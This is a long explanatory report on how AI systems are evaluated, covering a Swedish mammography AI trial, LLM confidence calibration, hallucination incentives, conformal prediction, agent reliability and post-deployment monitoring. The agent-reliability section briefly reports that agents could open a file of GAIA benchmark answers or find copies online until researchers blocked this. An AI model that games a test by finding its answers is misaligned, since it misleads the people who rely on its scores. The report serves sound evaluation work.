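The trial tested one product with one model of mammography machine at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, who praised the trial but listed these as limits. He added that the researchers had not recorded race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the system worked equally well for different groups.

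The radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most easily. A clinic that gave its single readings to newer staff would be using a method the trial did not test.

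American radiologists discussed the trial's limits in Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate, and Amy Patel called for American trials with single readers. Wendie Berg noted that the trial covered only one round of screening, so the benefits might not last. But she also thought the software had been widely validated in diverse populations, which makes the Swedish setting less of a concern.

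A different product may need new settings for live use even if it has done well on stored images. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and it found more cancers than the first human reader. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, when the researchers then ran a silent trial at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset the threshold because the live images differed too much from the earlier ones.

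A newer version of the same product can behave differently. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms.

| Share given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All mammograms | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
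| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologists' false positives | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was better overall, but not for every woman. Eleven cancers found at screening no longer received the top score, so under the Swedish rule one radiologist would have read those mammograms instead of two. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down. Larsen and colleagues point out that the effect on recalls and false positives is unknown, because no radiologist had used the new scores to make decisions.

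### Whether trials can keep up

The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. Version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024, so the tested version was out of date before anyone knew its effect on interval cancers. Lång said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions had already started using the method. Her team had written in 2023, based on the interim results, that hospitals could consider it.

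Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials suit medical AI poorly. Developers update their models, and medical practice changes, faster than researchers can finish a trial. A model can also alter the data used to judge it. If an alert leads doctors to treat high-risk patients early and those patients recover, a model retrained on their records may wrongly rate similar patients as low-risk. Fosset and colleagues propose monitoring systems continuously and starting a formal trial when the monitoring raises concerns. They also favour adaptive trials, in which researchers can change parts of the design as results come in.

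Their example of a model made outdated by change, Epic's first sepsis model, supports the argument poorly because its main faults were there from the start. An early trial could have caught them.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* goes further, proposing that the AI itself be allowed to change during a trial. It cites early-stage drug trials, which for more than 30 years have used incoming results to decide which treatment the next patient gets. But such a trial of AI would measure the average effect of several versions, and the last one, which hospitals would go on to use, may have been tested the least.

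The case for randomised trials is that AI systems with good technical results often fail to help patients. *Beyond the algorithm* cites a review of 86 randomised trials of medical AI from 2018 to 2023, nearly half of which found no improvement in patient outcomes. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but doctors who could consult it scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%. Testing the model alone would not have shown how little it improved doctors' scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of systems in live use, calls for randomised trials at several hospitals that measure outcomes such as deaths, because there is still limited evidence that these systems change what happens to patients.

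Such trials are still rare. According to *Development to implementation to evaluation*, researchers in the United States had run only 26 randomised trials of AI algorithms by 2024. But they need not disrupt care. The Swedish women were coming for screening anyway and could opt out, and the existing image system did the random allocation. The American paper describes a trial built into a hospital's Epic patient records, and its researchers think other hospitals that use Epic could adapt the design. Cheaper checks, such as comparing two versions on stored images, can then help decide which updates need a new trial.

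Britain's EDITH trial is designed to avoid relying on a single AI product. Its entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out a plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres between May 2026 and November 2028. Each centre will use one approved product, allocated at random, and compare ordinary double reading with two ways of using AI. In one, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, it sorts mammograms by risk, much as in Sweden. Near the end, researchers will also compare the products on mammograms from the trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *Major AI breast cancer trial set to begin in England* puts the funding at £11 million, which is about £17 per woman.

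EDITH's main outcomes are the numbers of cancers detected and women recalled. These are a weaker measure than the number of interval cancers, but the researchers will analyse them sooner. Counting interval cancers requires a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, so the NHS may have to decide whether to adopt AI before it knows how many of the extra cancers were dangerous.

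## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

In the Swedish trial, the software's risk score determined which mammograms got a second reader. Operators of other systems could save work in a similar way by acting on a system's high-confidence answers and sending the rest to a person. That is safe only if the high-confidence answers are right often enough and the operator knows how often they are right.

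### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p must be correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

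| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

ECE = (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.115

Confidence is 11.5 points too high on average. An operator who acted only on the top band would expect 25 errors and get 100.

A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help the operator tell right answers from wrong ones. The system in the table is right 72% of the time, so if it attached 72% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the operator couldn't tell which answers to trust more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this problem. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers measure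 it with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared difference between confidence and result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability is split among the many ways to word the same fact. Companies also often withhold token probabilities from customers.

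An operator can instead ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. But the percentage is generated text, and it may depend on how the operator words the request.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. An operator who compared them would have seen that the model was guessing. Comparing answers helps less when a model is consistently wrong. The same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

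### What training does to confidence

After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further, using human ratings, to produce the kind of answers people prefer. Raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so this training can reward a confident made-up answer over "I don't know".

OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the effect. The model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage of training and less so afterwards. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preference training also pushes stated percentages further towards certainty. But a study cited in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) found that stated percentages can be more reliable than token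 probabilities after such training. These findings are compatible if the training distorts token probabilities more than it distorts stated percentages.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports a pattern in models' internal activity that was a good indicator of how likely an answer was to be correct. The percentage the models stated followed a different, almost unrelated pattern. Using the first pattern to adjust the stated percentage greatly reduced calibration error, but a customer who reaches a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't make this adjustment.

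### How well recent models do

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some could not be answered without special access, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Five of the models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time, which would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

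Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367, which is about what a model would score if it claimed to be certain of every answer and got 37% of them wrong. An operator therefore can't assume that the stated confidence of a new model, or a cheaper one from the same company, is equally trustworthy. Because the test used only 200 questions and one volunteer, it is better for identifying very poor models than for ranking good ones.

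How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how close an estimate had to be to count as correct. When estimates could be off by up to 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time. As the margin narrowed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the models moved towards overconfidence. An operator who checks calibration only on easy cases could therefore conclude that a model is too cautious and then trust it too much on hard ones. Confidence tracked correctness better in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

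### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, a model learns to imitate text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. They prove that generating valid statements is harder than recognising them:

error rate in generating ≳ 2 × error rate in classifying statements as valid or invalid

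If a model's probabilities fit its training text, and 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This result relies on simplifying assumptions, but it holds even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could remove many of these inventions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit. Companies use such scores to choose and tune models.

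They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a chance p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right therefore gains 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points.

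Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that no scoring rule can cure hallucination. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of the limits of its knowledge. They favour an external program that checks each claim against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. Such a program can work well where a good database exists, but their claim about internal representations is too strong, because researchers have since found a signal of accuracy inside models. Incentives also have some effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), training with moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

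Another objection is a mathematical proof, summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counters that a model can always abstain. That is true, but a model that abstained on everything would be useless, so operators need to know how many correct answers they must give up to avoid the wrong ones.

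*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) accepts penalties as a start but objects that they treat all answers on the same side of the threshold alike, whether the model's remaining probability lies on wrong answers or on "I don't know". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives without measuring how much each contributes. Nobody has shown that rewriting the main benchmarks would change how companies train their models.

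### Answering fewer questions

Selective answering means that a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. If confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, accuracy on the answered cases rises as coverage falls.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The share of questions each model answered can be calculated from its scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 without the penalty and 0.43 with it, so it was right on 71% of the questions, wrong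 on 28% and abstained on 1%.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy when it answered | Coverage with agreement check | Accuracy when it answered, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of all questions to 9%, but it also removed correct answers to another 10%. On an ordinary leaderboard, Gemini's score would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.61, which gives developers an incentive to leave such checks out. Operators would still have reason for caution, because 13% of Gemini's answers that passed the check were wrong, as were 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

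All four models abstained more when the instructions set a threshold equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error. Without the agreement check, they still scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, even if the model is poorly calibrated. For example, a hospital whose model assigns probabilities to four possible diagnoses could use it to produce lists that include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients.

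1. The hospital collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in building the model.
2. For each case, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with an error score of 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

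If the model gives a new patient's four diagnoses probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the list contains the first two.

The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same population as the 99. If so, the error score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. A poor model still meets the target, but its lists are longer and less useful.

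The 90% is an average over all patients. It doesn't apply separately to each group of patients, or to the cases where the list contains only one diagnosis, which are the ones a hospital would most like to act on. If half the lists had one diagnosis and were right 82% of the time, and the longer lists were right 98% of the time, the average would still be 90%.

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because a new patient's score is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose 90% of the hospital's past cases were routine, with the true diagnosis on the list 95% of the time, and 10% were complex, with a rate of 45%:

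(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 45%) = 90%

At a hospital where half the cases are complex, the same cut-off would give:

(0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 45%) = 70%

(These rates are invented.) The model and the cut-off haven't changed, and nothing in the lists would warn the staff.

A change in the model's settings can also break the guarantee, even if the cases stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models, aiming for lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The rate was 90.2% when the researchers set the cut-off under the same conditions as the test, but it worsened when they ran the models with different settings.

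Researchers have proposed ways to adjust for differences between new cases and past ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new one, which brought the results closer to the target on a broad set of exam questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a second model to estimate which subgroup a case belongs to, and its guarantee depends on how good those estimates are. Neither method can help much with kinds of cases that are missing from the past data.

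### How reliable agents are

An AI agent can succeed one day and fail the next on the same request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured this by running 15 models five times on each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

For consistency of results, they scored each task by how far its success rate was from an even split:

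consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The researchers also compared an agent's actions and resource use across runs.

Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances were simulated faults in a fifth of the agent's calls to other software, changed data formats, and instructions reworded with typos and abbreviations. To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded, then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and Brier score.

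They conclude that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability (the average of consistency, predictability and robustness) ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the scales. Every model scored at least 0.84 on robustness, which left little room to improve. An agent can also be consistent by always failing, and the least accurate one scored 0.80 for consistency of results.

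The separate measures are more informative. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistency of results, so about 16% to 23% of its tasks had mixed results over five identical attempts. Most agents handled software faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions made several noticeably less accurate, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

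Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate correct answers from wrong ones, has not improved on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent had an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying its failures. Setting aside the least confident results helped modestly on GAIA, but on the customer-service tasks it was no better for most models than setting results aside at random. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, so its results for each model are rough.

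Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to be perfectly accurate would also be reliable, but they note that current agents are far from that. Two agents with 90% accuracy can also differ greatly in how much checking they need. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, an operator can give that task to a person, but if it fails at random, the operator has to check everything.

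The benchmarks themselves had faults. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the Princeton group left those out. Marking a correct result as wrong makes a confident agent look overconfident, and calibration scores improved after those tasks were removed. The group also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers or find copies online, and it blocked access to both before publishing its final results. When a benchmark's answers are available to agents, its accuracy figures could partly measure how well the agents find them.

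The newest models in the Princeton tests came out in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Later models may be more reliable, but an operator can't infer that from a higher accuracy score.

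## Checking a system before and after it is put to use

An organisation that wants to rely on an AI system needs more evidence than an accuracy score. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is fit for a stated use and having someone independent check that evidence. It starts with a close reading of the seller's claim, before anyone runs the software.

### Matching the claim to the test

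*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, suggests asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only about 65% of them right, so some developers present a high score as proof of graduate-level reasoning. According to the brief, a high score mostly supports a narrower claim, that the model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions, and very weak evidence about reasoning in general.

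They judge the match by asking whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures what is claimed and holds in other settings. They also ask what happens when people act on the result. Workado's accuracy claim does not hold in other settings, which a customer could have learned from the students' published results without running the software.

This exercise takes little effort, but it relies on judgement, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of GPQA subjective. Even a claim that matches its test perfectly can be wrong for a particular hospital or city.

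### Who decided the right answers

Developers call the answers they treat as correct the "ground truth". For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 following managers at a large US hospital who were evaluating five AI tools for radiology. The developers reported AUROCs of 0.93 for a tool that reads mammograms and 0.99 for one that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. All five tools disappointed the managers in the hospital's own pilots. One tool meant to outline brain tumours included half the scalp in its outline.

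The managers found that the ground truth often left out much of what experts do in practice. The mammogram tool had outperformed radiologists who were not shown the patients' earlier images, although reading a mammogram without them counts as malpractice. The researchers' two accounts differ on how the developer labelled the cancers. The 2021 paper lists biopsy results, while *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a panel of radiologists judging a single mammogram. Either way, the test does little to show how the tool compares with radiologists in ordinary practice, who have the earlier images.

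The pilots had a similar weakness, because the hospital scored the tools mainly against the opinions of one or two of its own radiologists. Experts use different atlases to judge bone age and often disagree. When a tool disagreed with a radiologist, the managers couldn't tell which was wrong.

The managers still went ahead with three of the tools. One was a chest X-ray tool whose mistakes would change only the order in which radiologists read the scans. Another measured brain tumours, and one manager called the existing way of measuring them "horrible". Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask how the developer chose its labels, compare those labels with the standard that experts apply to their own work, and treat reluctance to answer as a warning sign.

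### How many cases a local test needs

Once an organisation has decided what counts as correct, it can test the system on its own records. The number it needs depends mostly on how rare the real cases are. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the formula for estimating sensitivity with 95% confidence:

real cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

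For a sensitivity near 80%, measured to within 5 percentage points, that is:

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 2% of records contain a real case, the organisation needs about 12,300 records (246 / 0.02). A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a month would take about a year to collect them. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts the number of records needed to a quarter, about 3,100.

Measuring specificity takes far fewer records than measuring sensitivity, because nearly every record is a non-case. About 250 records would be enough to estimate a specificity near 80% to within 5 points, but they would include only about five real cases. A small test can therefore measure overall accuracy precisely while providing almost no information about how many cases the system misses.

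About 385 alerts are enough to estimate a positive predictive value near 50% to within 5 percentage points, but checking only alerts doesn't show how many cases the system missed, because those are among the records it didn't flag. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 2%, only about one unflagged record in 220 is a missed case, so a reviewer who rechecked 1,000 of them would find four or five.

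Researchers often skip this calculation. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies published in leading eye journals in 2005. Only one of the studies reported working out its sample size in advance.

### A silent trial and a file format

A silent trial can show whether a system will work on the data that arrive each day, which old records can't. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto for a neural network that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery for a blockage.

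The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from its original data. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. It flagged all 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed.

The new patients were younger and the obstruction was more often on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The first test could not have revealed this fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

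The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, 75 of them obstructed. The AUROC recovered to 0.91. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 97% and specificity 54%. That works out at about 73 correct alerts and 293 false ones, so four in five alerts were still false.

Not all silent trials are this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what on-site clinicians established about the patient. No formal guidelines exist for these trials. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney study, leads a project to write guidelines and wants silent trials to be mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines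 for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Even a good silent trial can't show what people will do with the output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial at Penda, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, of a language-model assistant that warns clinicians of possible mistakes. Penda gave the assistant to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, recording the warnings they would have seen. The team had to watch clinicians at work to discover that slow computer systems were delaying the advice, a problem that testing before launch had missed.

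Language models also change more often than the kidney model did. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions and customers alter their prompts and documents. A silent trial covers only the configuration the organisation tested. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after the model, its instructions, sources or permissions change.

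Most US hospitals report some local checking. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that, of those using machine learning in 2024, 70.7% evaluated its accuracy, 56.9% checked for bias and 58.1% monitored it after launch. Healthcare Dive gives higher figures from a federal report on predictive AI, with 82% evaluating accuracy, 74% checking for bias and 79% monitoring after launch. The first study counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, which may explain part of the gap. Both sets of figures are self-reported and don't show how good the checks were. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that develop their own models are more likely to test locally, probably because the two tasks require similar skills. Hospitals that buy all their models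 may therefore be the least able to check a seller's claims.

### Claim, argument and evidence

After testing a system, an organisation still has to explain why the results show that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) warns that passing a silent trial does not by itself justify using a system on patients. A safety case provides the explanation by setting out a claim, an argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and Waymo uses one when it releases new software.

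The Toronto researchers did not publish a safety case for the kidney model, but a short one might read:

- Claim: doctors at this hospital can use the model to decide which infants need an invasive test soon, because it flags at least 95% of the kidneys that will need surgery.
- Argument: the model works on the hospital's current images and machines, and an infant it misses will have another ultrasound within six months, before serious harm occurs.
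- Evidence: the second silent trial, its results for each make of ultrasound machine, and the hospital's follow-up schedule.

An AUROC of 0.91 doesn't reveal several gaps in the evidence, so an outside examiner should look for ways the claim could be false. The measured sensitivity was 97%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 93% to 100%, so the trial hasn't shown that the true figure is at least 95%. The 75 obstructed kidneys also came from only 28 children, some of whom had several scans, so they provide less information than 75 unrelated cases. A follow-up schedule doesn't show that families attend the appointments, and nothing on the list shows that six months is soon enough.

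Some safety targets are too strict to prove by testing. A software architect interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) aims for no more than one failure per 100 million hours in driver-assistance systems. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. The safety case then has to rely on design features, such as backup systems and limits on what the software may do, and these features need evidence of their own.

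Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. The defence ministry had hired a second company as an independent adviser, but that company endorsed the work without checking it properly. Outside review is useful only if the reviewers have the time, access and incentive to find faults.

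### Monitoring, appeals and a stopping rule

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings as they were when it was written, so after launch the organisation has to check whether it still holds. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that AI governance needs continuing evaluation with a basis in law, because short tests before launch reveal little about later effects.

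To detect drift, staff can recheck a random sample of decisions each month without seeing the system's answers. They also need to decide in advance how many errors would make them switch the system off. For example, a benefits agency that expects its software to be wrong in 5% of cases and rechecks 200 decisions a month would expect to find about 10 errors.

| Switch off at | Chance of a needless shutdown each month, if the error rate is still 5% | Chance of a shutdown each month, if the error rate has doubled to 10% |
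|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | 8% | 91% |
| 20 errors | 0.3% | 54% |

The first rule would catch most doublings within a month, but about once a year it would also stop a system that was working as expected. The second would almost never stop a working system, but it could take several months to catch a doubling. The right choice depends on how much harm the errors do and how well the agency can manage without the software. If the agency waits until errors appear before choosing a limit, staff who depend on the system will have reasons to explain the errors away.

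Logs of overrides can give an earlier warning. If caseworkers who used to reject one recommendation in 20 begin to reject one in five, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the rejections are correct. The log should include the system's answer, the person's decision and the reason for it. It should also include the eventual outcome, because an override alone shows only that the person and the system disagreed.

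People affected by a decision need a way to challenge it, because they often know facts that the system lacks. Few people appealed in Michigan, so an agency can't use appeals in place of random checks. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose that operators record how long appeals take and how they end. They would also require a defined use, independent checks, monitoring, a named person or body responsible, and a preset trigger for withdrawal. Under their scheme, a system that lacks any of these six requirements may not go into use, however well it does on the others. But the scheme marks each requirement only yes or no, so a documented appeal process that rarely corrects mistakes could get the same mark as a good one.

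There is little evidence that organisations do all this. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It found a prospective study of performance after release in only 9.0% of the documents. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, likewise found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

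### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level and their metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include many decisions about public benefits, policing and electricity supply. The act also requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. It sets no general minimum for accuracy, and for most of these uses providers assess their own compliance. A buyer would therefore get a stated accuracy figure to check, but an outsider would not necessarily have tested it.

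These duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so there is no record yet of whether providers comply or whether their declared figures match performance in use.

US federal agencies have had similar duties since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

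A deadline like this can leave a system in use before its required checks are complete, as happened with the immigration app Mobile Fortify. The Department of Homeland Security listed the app's checks as unfinished in its 2025 inventory, but the year allowed for compliance had not yet run out, so the entry doesn't prove a breach. The memorandum does not bind state agencies, local police or private hospitals, so it would not have covered Michigan's benefits system or Roseville's cameras. In a separate law review article, Ho and co-authors argue that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process already implies a duty to evaluate systems that decide people's cases.

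Singapore's voluntary AI Verify programme provides a testing framework and software that companies can use on their own systems. A 2025 pilot paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The programme can help buyers ask for comparable evidence, but it does not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Checking can cost more than the software. A reviewer who spends five minutes finding the right answer for each of 12,300 records would take about 1,000 hours, or six months, to check them all. Small hospitals would struggle to pay for that, and they already use predictive AI less than large hospitals do, according to federal figures. The cost varies widely, though. Toronto was already testing its beach water every day, so it could have checked the forecasts for almost nothing. Small hospitals could reduce their costs by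 pooling their records to measure sensitivity, and each could then run a short silent trial to look for local faults.

Sellers may refuse to reveal how a product works because the details are trade secrets. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* reports that this secrecy has stopped public agencies from verifying what they bought. But a buyer can do many checks without the code. If the contract allows testing and requires notice of updates, the buyer can run the product on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Some of these cases have to be kept from the seller. MITRE found that some agencies gave a company all their data and forgot to keep any for a test. Secrecy remains a serious obstacle when the examiner needs to know how the developer chose its labels or training data.

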